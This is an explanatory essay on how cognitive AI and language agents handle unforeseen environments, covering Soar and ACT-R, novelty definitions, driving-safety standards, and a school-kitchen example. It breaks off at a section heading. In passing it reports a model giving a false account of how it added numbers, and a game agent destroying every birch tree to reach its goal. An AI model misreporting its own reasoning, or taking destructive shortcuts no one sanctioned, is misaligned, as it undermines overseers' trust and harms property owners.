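# Cognitive AI in unforeseen environments: human oversight, explainability and accountability

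## What cognitive AI is, and what people ask of its decisions

Cognitive AI is artificial intelligence with a broad set of the abilities that psychologists study in people, such as learning, reasoning, planning and self-monitoring. The term applies to any system with these abilities, however it works inside. Companies now use such systems to write software, deal with customers and carry out tasks on the web, and sooner or later the systems encounter situations nobody prepared them for. People affected by a decision made in such a situation usually want to know whether somebody could have stopped it, why the system made it, and who is accountable for it.

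### Where the name comes from

The word "cognitive" came into AI from psychology. In the 1970s and 1980s researchers began to write programs that modelled the fixed parts of the mind, the memory systems and processes that stay the same whether a person is doing sums or driving a car. They called such a program a cognitive architecture. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, defines one as the memory systems, data representations, processes and interfaces of an intelligent agent that do not depend on any particular task. Knowledge about a task is added to this structure, and the program can learn more of it without the structure changing.

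Many architectures store know-how as production rules, each of which pairs a condition with an action. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reprints an example that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon published in 1972, a thermostat with four rules. Between 70 and 72 degrees Fahrenheit, it does nothing. Below 70, if the furnace is off, it turns the furnace on, and above 72, if the furnace is on, it turns the furnace off. Below 32, it calls for repairs and switches on an electric heater. Anybody can read these rules and work out what the thermostat will do and why. Anybody can also see that the rules allow for a broken furnace but not a broken thermometer. If the thermometer sticks at 71 while the house freezes, the "do nothing" rule matches and the thermostat does nothing.

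Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom created in the early 1980s, is a much larger program on the same principle. It keeps a description of the present situation in a working memory and checks its rules against it. The matching rules propose and rank possible actions, and Soar carries out the best one, then repeats the cycle. If no action qualifies, or if several tie, Soar registers an impasse, an explicit signal that its knowledge is insufficient to choose an action, and sets up a subproblem to resolve it. It stores the solution as a new rule, so that the same difficulty need not stop it again.

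ACT-R, the work of the psychologist John Anderson, also runs on rules but is designed to have human limits. It has a fixed set of small memory slots, and how quickly it can retrieve a fact depends on how recently and how often it has used that fact. Laird explains that ACT-R is mainly for modelling human behaviour, while Soar is mainly for building general agents. Both are still in use, and researchers now combine them with language models, as in *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (2026). Within AI, though, such architectures became less popular over several decades. Sumers and colleagues say this happened because the programs work only where logical statements can describe the world and because they need many rules in advance.

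Businesses took up the word later and used it more freely. IBM's question-answering system Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and the company then sold a line of products as "cognitive computing". AIwire's *IBM Promotes Era of Cognitive Computing* (2015) reported that IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, gave a keynote speech on the same day that an eight-page IBM insert on cognitive computing ran in the *New York Times*. In *Computing, Cognition, and the Future of Knowing*, an article for the Computing Research Association, the IBM executive John Kelly defined cognitive systems as those that "learn at scale, reason with purpose, and naturally interact with humans". He added that the machines would not be autonomous and would only advise people, who would decide how to act. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, complain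 with good reason that "cognitive computing" became a label for almost anything that could interact with a person. Kelly's reassurance is also out of date, because autonomy is now much of what developers sell.

### Language models and agents

Most of today's cognitive AI is built on language models. A language model is a program that takes some text and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. It has learned P(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁, …, *w*ᵢ₋₁), the probability of each next word given all the words before it. After "I went to the", both "market" and "beach" are likely. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

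Training produces these probabilities. A computer processes an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, until its predictions fit the text. Further training favours answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. No programmer writes the methods that the model ends up using. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledges in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that it does not understand "how models do most of the things they do".

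In machine learning, a policy is whatever determines a system's next action from its current situation. The thermostat's policy is its four rules. The policy of a system based on a language model is spread across billions of parameters, so nobody can read it directly. Sumers and colleagues present this as a tradeoff, because language models handle a wider range of tasks than the older programs, whose rules people could read.

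An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions it chooses itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a similar definition but also requires that the agent do this "with little to no human oversight". In the simplest kind of language agent, ordinary software describes the current situation in text, the model selects an action, and the software carries it out and returns the result as text.

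Many agents also produce written reasoning, in which the model works through a problem step by step before it answers. This often improves the answer. The reasoning also looks like an explanation of the answer, but it may not be one.

Modern language agents share features with older cognitive architectures such as Soar. Sumers and colleagues describe a language agent much as one might describe Soar, with a working memory, a long-term memory and a repeating decision cycle. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) recommends copying such designs deliberately, partly because people find the resulting agents easier to interpret. In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) compared ten historical architectures with forty-two modern systems and found that much had carried over or been reinvented, including adaptive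 memory and recovery from failure. However, they found that no modern system had Soar's complete method for handling an impasse, when it runs out of knowledge: identify the kind of failure, work on it in a separate space, and store the fix as a rule. Different systems have different parts of this method. These findings are provisional because a second reader has not yet checked the classification.

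### Ten faculties, and the ones a new situation strains

"A broad set of abilities" is vague, and in March 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind published a list that makes it less so. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, draw on psychology and neuroscience to divide intelligence into ten faculties. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can match people across the whole range of thinking.)

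| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in and processing images, sound, text and other input |
| Generation | Producing text, speech, movements or actions on a computer |
| Attention | Concentrating limited resources on what matters |
| Learning | Gaining knowledge or skill from experience, study or teaching |
| Memory | Storing information and getting it back later |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions |
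| Metacognition | Knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | Planning, holding back habits, switching approach |
| Problem solving | Combining other faculties to overcome an obstacle |
| Social cognition | Reading social situations and responding suitably |

They propose testing each of a system's faculties with tasks the system cannot have seen before, giving the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and plotting where the system falls within the human results. This produces a profile of the system's stronger and weaker faculties instead of a single score.

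Their definitions suggest that a new situation tests four faculties most, though they do not rank the faculties this way. For example, an agent might order food every night for a school kitchen, always from the same wholesaler. Then, one Sunday night, the wholesaler has gone bankrupt, and its website leads to a liquidator selling off mixed pallets. Nobody who built or bought the agent had anticipated this.

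The agent has to learn on the spot what the new site is and how it works. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or "in-context", from the text they are given during a task. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) likewise lists persistent online learning among the things current models lack. What the agent learns about liquidators on Sunday may be gone by Monday unless the software around the model has saved a note.

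The agent also needs metacognition, which in the taxonomy includes knowing one's own limits, estimating soundly how likely an action is to succeed, and noticing one's own errors. It must recognise that a year of correct orders is poor evidence about tonight's order. It needs executive functions to suppress the practised response, pressing "reorder", which is now wrong, and to drop the old plan while keeping the goal of a safe lunch for several hundred children. It then needs problem solving to find the lunch somewhere else.

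Tests for most of these abilities are limited. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), the announcement that accompanied the taxonomy, names five faculties where the gap in evaluation is largest: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The list includes three of the four faculties the kitchen agent needs most. Buyers and regulators therefore have the least test evidence for how a system will handle new situations.

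Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that their taxonomy has limits. They offer the ten faculties as a hypothesis, and researchers still have to show how a weakness in any one of them affects real work. The list also leaves out what they call propensities, meaning what a system tends to do as opposed to what it can do. For example, an agent may be able to spot its own mistake but carry on without correcting it.

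### Likeness in ability and likeness in mechanism

Burnell and colleagues deliberately describe what a system accomplishes, not how it does so. The case of Centaur shows that the two can be hard to keep separate. Its developers further trained an existing language model, Llama 3.1 70B, on more than ten million decisions that people had made in 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicted human choices well across many kinds of task, and its developers proposed it as a candidate for a unified theory of human cognition.

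Da Pelo and colleagues reject the inference from humanlike performance to humanlike mechanisms, which they call the "ascription fallacy". Centaur was trained to match human answers, so one would expect it to match them whatever its internal mechanisms. They also tested other language models on one of the standard experiments. These models had no special training for it, only a description of the task's structure, but they fit the human answers almost as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant.

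They go further and say that systems such as Watson or GPT-5 should not be called "cognitive", because their mechanisms are not human. This rule is reasonable for psychologists, who want to explain people. It matters less to a school that uses an AI agent in its kitchen, because what gets ordered depends on the agent's abilities.

The opposite mistake is to deny that a system has an ability because it does not work as a human does. To guard against both errors, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows from linguistics the distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, how that capacity shows on a given occasion. A model may fail a test of understanding other people's false beliefs because it cannot answer in the required format, even though the probabilities it gives to the possible answers show that it has the capacity. Passing a test once is also weak evidence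 of competence. *Six misconceptions about large language models* frames the practical question as which tasks a system can perform reliably. Whether human likeness helps predict behaviour outside those tasks is a separate question.

How a model reaches an answer matters when someone asks for an explanation. Anthropic's researchers traced how one of its smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models add by another unfamiliar method, representing numbers as points along a helix and manipulating that helix.

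The model got the sum right but misdescribed how it did so. Anthropic acknowledges that its tracing captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short prompts, but the mismatch here is clear enough. It does no harm in arithmetic, where anyone can check the answer. There is no known right answer for the liquidator's pallets, so the school may have to rely mostly on the agent's own account.

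### Oversight, explainability and accountability

Human oversight means that people monitor a system in use and have the power to correct, override or stop it. Explainability means that people can get a true and usable account of why a system decided as it did. Accountability means that an identifiable party has a duty to answer for a decision and bear its consequences. Policies often demand all three together, but any one can be present without the other two.

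Suppose the kitchen agent leaves the liquidator's site, finds another wholesaler and orders bread rolls that contain sesame. On Monday a pupil with an allergy falls ill. The catering company is accountable, since its contract makes it liable for every meal, and it pays without argument. But there was no human oversight of the order, which went through at two in the morning while the manager, who had the authority to cancel it, was asleep. There is also no reliable explanation for the choice. The agent's log gives "closest match to usual product" as the reason, but the model wrote that afterwards and may have chosen the rolls because the web page listed them first.

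If a manager had been awake and cancelled the rolls on a hunch, that would have been oversight, but the manager would not have understood the agent's choice. If engineers had traced the order to a product page that left out the allergens, the school would have a full explanation, but the caterer, the software firm and the wholesaler might each cite a contract clause that puts the loss on someone else.

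In ordinary times, oversight, explainability and accountability depend largely on preparation. The manager knows which orders to check because she knows which ones tend to go wrong. Engineers can compare a puzzling choice with a thousand normal ones, and lawyers write contracts around the accidents they can imagine. When a wholesaler goes bankrupt on a Sunday night, some of that preparation no longer helps, and perhaps one safeguard loses more than another. Which of the three can people still ensure when nobody foresaw the situation?

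## What makes an environment unforeseen

A situation can be new without being unforeseen. The designers of the four-rule thermostat gave it a rule for a broken furnace, so the furnace's first failure is new to the thermostat but not unforeseen. They wrote no rule for a stuck thermometer, so that situation would remain unforeseen even if it happened every winter.

An unforeseen environment is a situation that matters to the task but lies outside the system's design scope, the range of situations its makers had in mind when they built and trained it. *Requirements for Recognition and Rapid Response to Unfamiliar Events* (Wray, Jones and Laird, 2025) explains that an agent in the open world could meet infinitely many situations, while its makers have limited money and time to train it. They therefore have to assume something about where it will work. The makers of a self-driving car for North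 America, for example, might reasonably train it only to drive on the right. Such assumptions, stated or tacit, together define the design scope.

An environment can be unforeseen in this sense even if the system's makers know about it. All car makers know about snow, for example, but some assume that their cars will not drive in it, so snowfall can still put a car in an unforeseen environment. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that an unforeseen event can force a car out of its intended conditions at short notice, so the car needs a reasonably safe response even outside those conditions.

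### Three ways out of the design scope

Wray and colleagues sort these situations by what the agent lacks.

- **Out of distribution.** A car trained on roads with speed limits mostly below 100 miles an hour has to drive much faster. It can measure its speed, but nothing in its experience tells it with any confidence how to act at such values.
- **Out of designed-feature scope.** A lane-following system that never saw snow in training has to use its camera on a snowy road. The picture contains useful information, but the system lacks the features to make use of it.
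- **Out of observation.** A car near an active volcano has sensors that cannot tell lava from rock. It plans its way around lava exactly as it would around a boulder.

The kitchen agent could encounter all of these. An order for 5,000 lunches is out of distribution if the agent has never bought more than 600. The liquidator's pallets are out of designed-feature scope if the software has fields for product, price and pack size but none for "assorted, sold as seen". A failed freezer in the warehouse is out of observation, because the agent sees only web pages. Better reasoning might help the agent handle the first two cases. To find out about the freezer, it needs another source of information, such as a phone call.

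Wray and colleagues are not quite consistent about out-of-distribution situations. Their introduction contrasts these with out-of-scope situations, which they say differ in kind and not just in quantity, but their table lists them as a category of out-of-scope situation. The table's classification is better, because a car going 150 miles an hour is outside what its makers planned for, whether the difference is one of kind or only of quantity. Wray and colleagues also note that research on learning agents has concentrated on out-of-distribution situations and neglected the other two categories.

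### How different, and does it matter?

These categories do not specify how large a difference must be to count. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) offers an exact test. It distinguishes the state of the world, *w*, which the agent can never access directly, from the observation the agent receives, *x* = *P*(*w*), where *P* stands for the sensors and any processing outside the agent. A record, *E*, contains every world state the agent has encountered, including any it does not remember. A function, *D*, measures how much two states differ for the purposes of the task, and a threshold, δ, sets how much difference the task can ignore.

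A new state *w*′ is a **world novelty** if

min *D*(*w*, *w*′) > δ, taken over every *w* in *E*.

This means that even the most similar past state differs from the new one by more than the threshold. **Observation novelty** applies the same test to states as they appear through the sensors. **Agent novelty** depends on the agent's response and occurs when the agent cannot match the observation to anything it knows, or assigns it to a category reserved for new things. If the agent matches the observation to the wrong thing, it has not registered a novelty.

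People have to choose the threshold, and a poor choice gives absurd results. In *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023), an agent whose model of the world gives enemy missiles a maximum range of 50 kilometres encounters one that flies 51. The missile counts as a novelty if the threshold is zero, but not if it is two kilometres. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) uses no threshold and counts any element absent from the agent's earlier training environments as a novelty. Taken literally, this definition makes every unfamiliar number plate a novelty for a self-driving car.

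Even a large difference may be harmless, so Boult and colleagues add a measure of regret. This is the loss from the action the agent took minus the loss from the best action it could have taken:

*R* = ℓ(*w*, *a*) − ℓ(*w*, *a*\*).

Nobody can know the regret attached to an unknown thing in advance. It becomes calculable only after the agent has acted.

Their worked example is CartPole, a standard exercise in which an agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right 50 times a second. The agent fails if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves too far to one side. About a dozen numbers describe this environment, including gravity, the length of the pole and the strength of a push. The agent receives only four: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Before each push, it simulates both options one step ahead and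 picks the one that should leave the pole closer to upright.

Boult and colleagues changed the world but left the agent's simulation as it was. They measured dissimilarity as the error in the agent's predictions when it acted in the new world. Changing gravity made the predictions wrong, so the change was a novelty in both the world and the observations. Yet the agent balanced the pole about as well as before. Its performance collapsed only at physical limits, such as when a push was too weak to counter gravity. This is probably because the agent has only two options, and a wrong prediction does no harm as long as it still ranks them correctly.

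A steady sideways force on the cart, by contrast, changed which push was best, and the agent did worse the further the real force was from the one it assumed. Once the force exceeded the strength of the agent's own push, no choice could keep the pole upright.

Boult and colleagues distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones by how much regret an agent would incur if it kept acting in the way that was best in the old world. A change matters to the task if carrying on as before would give a worse result than adapting. By that test, the sideways force matters and moderate changes in gravity do not. The wholesaler's bankruptcy matters even if the kitchen agent handles it brilliantly, because pressing "reorder" would have left the children without lunch.

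Novelty can occur in the world, the observation or the agent without occurring in all three, and Boult and colleagues name the mixed cases. The kitchen examples here illustrate their definitions.

| Type | Definition | In the school kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | New in the world and in the observation, and the agent recognises it | The agent reaches the liquidator's site and flags it as unfamiliar |
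| Ignored | New in the world or the observation, but the agent does not register it | The agent takes a mixed pallet for the usual product |
| Imperceptible | New in the world, but the observation looks familiar | The baker adds sesame to the rolls and leaves the product page unchanged |
| Faux (false) | Nothing new in the world, but the observation is new or the agent treats it as new | A loading error scrambles the usual page and the agent reports a new site |
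| Managed | New in the world, with little or no regret | The wholesaler moves warehouse and deliveries arrive as before |
| Nuisance | Regret judged on the whole world and regret judged on the observations disagree | The best order anyone could place from the product page still makes a pupil ill |

The types overlap. Changed gravity in CartPole is both ignored and managed. The stuck thermometer is imperceptible because 71 degrees is the thermostat's most familiar reading. Ignored novelty can also be disastrous. Chadwick and colleagues describe a simulated mission in which an AI agent sends a fighter jet past missile launchers whose range has grown. The agent does not detect the change and keeps sending aircraft, which the missiles destroy. A supervisor who waits for the agent to report something odd would not learn about the missiles' longer range or the sesame.

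### Sorting surprises by what has changed

*Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), from the American military research agency DARPA, announced a research programme on situations that "violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment, or their interactions". This is close to the idea of leaving the design scope. The programme ran until 2023 and classified novelties by the part of the world that changes. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) gives the final version of this classification, with examples from chess.

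| Category | What is new | Chess example |
|---|---|---|
| Single entities | Objects | The board has more columns |
| | Agents | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| | Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Multiple entities | Relations | Rooks and bishops start in each other's places |
| | Interactions | Capturing a piece removes the capturer's own piece |
| Complex phenomena | Environment | Every three turns, all pieces move forward one square |
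| | Goals | To win, a player must capture one piece of each type |
| | Events | Captured pieces return after a delay |

Pat Langley, who contributed to that introduction, had earlier defined novelty in terms of the general structure of environments. In *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, Langley (2019) describes any environment by its space and time, the structures in it, the processes that change them and the constraints they obey. A novelty is a transformation of one of these. He imagines an underwater vehicle built for shallow coastal water that strays into a new region, where unfamiliar kelp fouls its propellers, its sonar returns distorted echoes, and new chemical reactions near a volcanic vent degrade its batteries. The kelp is a new structure and the battery reaction is a new process, while a change in the rules of a race would be a new constraint.

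Langley is interested in sudden, unannounced changes that last and make the agent perform worse. Changed gravity in CartPole would therefore not qualify, although it passes Boult and colleagues' test for novelty.

### Can anyone list what nobody foresaw?

Testers can use schemes like these to write software that generates surprises of every listed type. However, it is unclear whether any such scheme could be complete. DARPA presented its first hierarchy as a draft that might have missing or redundant levels, and Chadwick and colleagues concede that the later eight levels do not necessarily cover every novelty.

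Boult and colleagues think incompleteness is unavoidable. A theory that generates novelties starts from defined worlds and applies a list of permitted transformations. The worlds and transformations determine every possible result, so they describe a closed world. Boult and colleagues' own definition tests a situation only after it occurs, much as an equation can define a circle without giving a procedure for drawing it.

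The first part of this argument is sound. A generator produces only what its rules allow, however long it runs, just as a program that prints even numbers never prints a seven. But a closed list is incomplete only if the world contains something relevant that the list cannot express, and no definition can establish that fact about the world. In principle, somebody could list every possible arrangement of matter and omit nothing, but the list would be useless because nobody could find the bankrupt wholesaler in it. Broad headings are little better, since "events" covers the bankruptcy but does not help a designer prepare for it. The argument therefore succeeds against any list specific enough to help somebody prepare, which is the kind people want.

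It also applies, in practice, to the framework Boult and colleagues prefer. Before running their test, someone has to choose the variables that describe the world and the function that compares its states. CartPole, for example, has no variable for fire, so if the pole burned, the test would detect nothing until the fire changed one of the chosen variables. Boult and colleagues warn against deciding too confidently in advance what matters to a task. They add that, in general, only an oracle, an imagined observer with access to the full record and the true measure of difference, could tell whether a state is really novel.

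Complete openness would not be desirable. Langley stresses in *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning* that a learner needs some built-in bias to guide it. Designers also have to make some assumptions to build a system at all.

### Risks, rare cases and unknown hazards

Safety engineers have a partial way around the problem, which is to estimate how often something goes wrong without knowing what it will be.

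Ordinary risk calculation starts from a named harm. The international standards body ISO (2022) defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A caterer can calculate the risk of late deliveries from a year of records. Rare harms that have been listed are harder to quantify, but people can still prepare for them. For example, a tree seldom falls across the road 50 metres ahead of a car, yet anybody can write a test for it. Armed forces train on large collections of such "what if" scenarios. An unforeseen environment is one that no risk calculation or training plan specifically includes.

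ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, comes closest to the notion of an unforeseen environment. It deals with cars that do something dangerous even though nothing has broken, because their specification or technology falls short. For example, the specification may omit an uncommon road sign. The standard sorts driving scenarios into four classes, by whether they are known or unknown and whether they are hazardous. Its goal, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), is to minimise the set that is both unknown and hazardous, though the standard provides no method for measuring the size of that set. A smaller set also doesn't guarantee a lower risk. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the set's size reflects the number of scenarios, and one common scenario can do more harm than a thousand rare ones.

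According to *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), an unknown scenario can come from an unknown factor or from an unknown combination of known ones. Twenty yes-or-no factors, such as rain, glare or a slippery surface, allow more than a million combinations. The San Francisco blackout that stranded driverless taxis, for example, combined events that people had foreseen individually but not together.

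In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) set out how a manufacturer can limit the danger from scenarios it cannot list. Their example is automatic emergency braking, which can cause a rear-end collision if it brakes the car for no reason. The manufacturer divides the distance that all vehicles drive in a year, *M*, by the number of rear-end collisions, *A*. The result, *B* = *M*/*A*, is the average distance human drivers travel between these collisions. False braking must be no more frequent than the collisions are.

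The manufacturer then drives test cars and counts how often they brake falsely. If false braking occurs independently and on average once every *B* kilometres, the chance of driving τ kilometres without it is *e*^(−τ/*B*). That chance falls below 5 per cent when τ is about three times *B*. So if human drivers had one rear-end collision per million kilometres, three million kilometres without false braking would be good evidence that the system meets the standard. The manufacturer doesn't need to know which shadows or signs might have triggered false braking. For highly automated cars, though, Betschinske and colleagues find that the same derivation requires an infeasible amount of driving.

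The calculation also assumes a constant rate, which means that future roads must resemble the test roads. It covers unknown scenarios that already exist and that test cars have a fair chance of meeting, but not scenarios that have yet to arise. The kitchen agent's year of correct orders has the same weakness, since the wholesaler was trading normally every night that year. ISO 21448 partly allows for this by requiring manufacturers to keep monitoring cars after release, which helps more with the second occurrence of a new scenario than with the first.

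An unknown hazardous scenario is also not quite the same as an unforeseen environment. When a car on an ordinary motorway brakes because it misclassifies a road sign as a vehicle, the situation is well within the design scope and only the failure is unexpected. Conversely, the standard excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse, even though they can be unforeseen.

### Unforeseen by whom?

A situation is novel relative to someone's experience and unforeseen relative to someone's assumptions. Holder and colleagues report that researchers often designed the tests for agents they had built, so the supposed novelties were not truly unanticipated. DARPA's SAIL-ON program put a firewall between its ten design teams and six evaluation teams. DARPA also preferred generators with unpredictable output to a large stock of prepared situations.

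The evaluators still knew what kinds of surprise they had built. Holder and colleagues accept that "true open-world tasks are those we have not yet considered", which no experiment can include. But an experiment only needs a situation that neither the agent nor its developers foresaw, and a firewall between the developers and the evaluators can provide that.

The person overseeing a system can be surprised when its designers are not. ISO notes that the behaviour a developer intends may not match what the driver expects, and that a driver may believe a function is on when it is off. In such cases the car does what its designers planned, and only the driver is surprised. Designers may also know of a weakness and leave it out of the manual. Conversely, the overseer may know of a problem that the designers did not foresee. Suppose the kitchen manager reads in Friday's local paper that the wholesaler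 is in trouble. By Sunday she is the only person who could have seen the problem coming, but she is asleep and the agent has no access to what she knows.

The system may even be better prepared than its designers. A language model has processed many pages about insolvency, so a liquidator's website may be more familiar to it than to the software firm that sold the agent.

### Does broad training leave anything new?

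One objection to the notion of an unforeseen environment is that perhaps very little remains outside a modern language model's design scope. CartPole agents and lane-following systems are narrow, but a language model has trained on a vast range of human writing, including writing about bankruptcies, snowstorms and lava.

The objection is strong when the problem is a missing feature. A model that can describe almost anything will seldom lack a concept for what is in front of it, so snow won't necessarily make it fail the way it makes a simple lane-follower fail. Wray and colleagues reply that, in an open world, nobody can assume that learned knowledge is complete and correct for the current situation. They are right that gaps are possible, but this doesn't show that gaps are common or serious.

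An agent with broad knowledge can still meet unforeseen situations. Knowing about lava does not help a car whose sensors cannot distinguish it from rock, and an agent can know about insolvency in general without knowing that its wholesaler failed on Friday. Some novelties also come from opponents who search for them. Holder and colleagues cite the cyclic attacks that defeat Go-playing programs, and warn that adversaries can now use AI to find such weaknesses. Breadth also affects where people use a system. Wray and colleagues observe that the more general an agent's tasks are, the more likely it is to leave its design scope. For example, a firm that trusts an agent to order bread may soon have it handle the payroll too, whereas a lane-following system is used only on the road.

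Broad training also makes it harder to know where the design scope ends. Boult and colleagues' test compares the present situation with the full record of the agent's experience. That record is a few columns of numbers for CartPole, but for a language model it includes more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Neither the school nor the software firm can therefore say with confidence whether the liquidator's page is new to the agent.

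## How an AI agent acts when its preparation runs out

The kitchen agent still has to order lunch, even if nobody can tell whether the liquidator's page is new to it. It has to recognise that something has changed, work out which of its assumptions has failed, revise its plan, and check that the revised plan worked.

The agent can go wrong at any of these steps. It may mistake the liquidator for the wholesaler and press "reorder". It may see the order fail, blame a slow connection and try again every ten minutes until morning. It may work out that the wholesaler is bankrupt but buy a mixed pallet anyway. Or it may find a good new supplier, fill the basket and stop without waiting for a confirmation.

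### A part for each step

Some researchers assign these steps to separate pieces of software. *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds* (Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that combines explicit facts and rules with neural networks, which learn from examples. Its task is to make a pogo stick in a game based on Minecraft. It has to chop wood, mine diamonds, trade, and tap a tree for rubber while a rival competes for the same materials.

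The agent stores each action with its preconditions and expected effects. A planner links these actions into a chain that produces a pogo stick. The agent can therefore predict the result of each step and compare it with what it observes. A mismatch is evidence that something has changed. Two neural networks also look for changes, one by detecting unusual images and the other by detecting unusual behaviour by other characters.

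The agent's diagnosis starts from the way the plan failed, which also determines the response.

- If the planner finds no plan at all, the agent lacks some piece of knowledge. When the crafting table is missing, for example, it may open the safe, visit other rooms or approach other characters.
- If a precondition unexpectedly fails, perhaps because someone has taken the wood, the agent corrects its picture of the world and plans again.
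- If an action has some of its expected effects but not others, the agent rewrites its description of that action and plans again.
- If an action has no effect, the agent can repeat it in case of bad luck, try it under new conditions (such as holding a tool), or try related actions. As a last resort it learns a new method by trial and error.

A separate team tested the agent on 288 changes, 72 of which its developers had never seen. Each test ran for 50 games, and the team introduced the change after the first 5 to 20. The basic version, without the trial-and-error learner or the behaviour monitor, correctly reported the change in 83.3 per cent of tests and made the pogo stick in 64.4 per cent of the games after the change. A conventional planning agent scored about as well before the changes but much worse after them.

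Detecting a change did not ensure that the basic agent could cope with it. The agent detected 92.2 per cent of changes to the general environment, such as wind, but reached its goal in only 41.1 per cent of those games. When other characters began to act in new ways, it detected only 61.1 per cent of the changes but reached its goal 94.4 per cent of the time, presumably because many of the changes hardly affected the task.

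Adding parts did not always help, either. The version with both the learner and the behaviour monitor was the best at detecting changes (88.7 per cent) but the worst at making pogo sticks (61.9 per cent). Goel and colleagues suspect a loop in which the learner's experiments disturbed the world, other characters reacted, and the monitor reported their reactions as new, which led the agent to investigate.

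In one test, the usual way of collecting rubber stopped working, and the agent had to break the tap to get it. The agent normally gave up, because its developers had limited its search to a manageable size and the limit excluded this option. It succeeded only on the rare occasions when the rival chopped down the tree. The agent then broke the tap to move it elsewhere, unexpectedly received rubber, and updated its rules.

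In another test, birch trees yielded no rubber, but oaks still did. The version with the learner destroyed every birch so that the planner could choose only oaks, a solution nobody had designed. This counts as a success in the game, but the owner of a real wood might object to losing the birches. Goel and colleagues also warn that where actions are irreversible, the learner may eliminate every route to the goal while it explores.

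### Eight requirements and the methods that miss them

Reaching the goal is therefore too low a standard. Wray and colleagues list eight things an agent should be able to do outside its design scope.

1. **Survive.** It generally avoids catastrophe, since a single failure may destroy it or cause serious damage.
2. **Cope with irreversibility.** It makes progress even though it cannot recover lost time or undo physical changes.
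3. **Scale.** It handles long, complex tasks with many objectives, some of them in conflict.
4. **Work with partial information.** It makes up for sensors that show only part of the situation.
5. **Adapt to an open world.** It learns new strategies and changes old ones.
6. **Adapt at any timescale.** It reacts quickly when it must and deliberates when it can.
7. **Persevere.** It responds sensibly at the first encounter and continues its mission.
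8. **Improve efficiently.** It does better after only a few similar encounters.

They then argue that every existing family of methods fails at least one of these.

| Method | What the agent does | Requirements it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge | Applies general knowledge from training | Adapting to an open world (5), because that knowledge may be incomplete or wrong |
| Long deliberation | Builds a new model of the situation or plans at length | Adapting at any timescale (6), and possibly perseverance (7) and survival (1) |
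| Fixed fallback | Does one prearranged thing, as when a drone returns to base | Perseverance (7) and improvement (8) |
| Return to the familiar | Steers back towards situations it knows | Irreversibility (2), perseverance (7) and improvement (8) |
| Slow learning | Carries on as before and adjusts gradually | Survival (1) |
| Ensemble that sorts novelties | Picks a response to suit the type of novelty | Adapting at any timescale (6), and it may overlook threats to survival (1) |
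| Ensemble with a time limit | Replans for a set time, then uses a fallback | Adapting at any timescale (6) and improvement (8) |

Goel and colleagues' agent is an ensemble that sorts novelties by type. The objection is that the same type of novelty can require different responses. If the kitchen agent discovers the bankruptcy at two in the morning, it has time to compare suppliers, but at eleven, with lunch at noon, it should probably buy sandwiches from the nearest supermarket. The list of methods also omits the obvious option of handing the decision to a person.

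Wray and colleagues base their own proposal on appraisal theories from psychology, which hold that people quickly judge any situation on a few general dimensions, including how novel and urgent it is, whether it helps their goals, and how much control they have. These judgments give rise to emotions. For example, an unexpected event beyond a person's control may bring relief if it suits their goals, or fear if it works against them. Wray and colleagues are interested in how these judgments aid decision-making. An artificial agent would make similar appraisals alongside its ordinary reasoning, and a further process, metareasoning, would use them to choose how to decide, such as by a quick rule of thumb or by careful planning.

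This would let the kitchen agent treat two in the morning and eleven o'clock differently. The proposal is still a hypothesis, however. Researchers have programmed appraisals before to simulate emotion, but Wray and colleagues present no implementation of their combined system. They leave open how to compute each appraisal, which strategy should go with which appraisals, and whether the process should run separately from ordinary reasoning.

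Their comparison is also rather generous to appraisal, because they credit it with what it could do while faulting existing methods for lacking guarantees. An agent that misjudges how urgent a situation is, or how much control it has, will choose the wrong strategy, and such mistakes seem most likely in unfamiliar situations. Appraisal also can't flag a novelty that looks familiar, such as lava that the car's sensors register as rock.

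### Language-model agents under hidden changes

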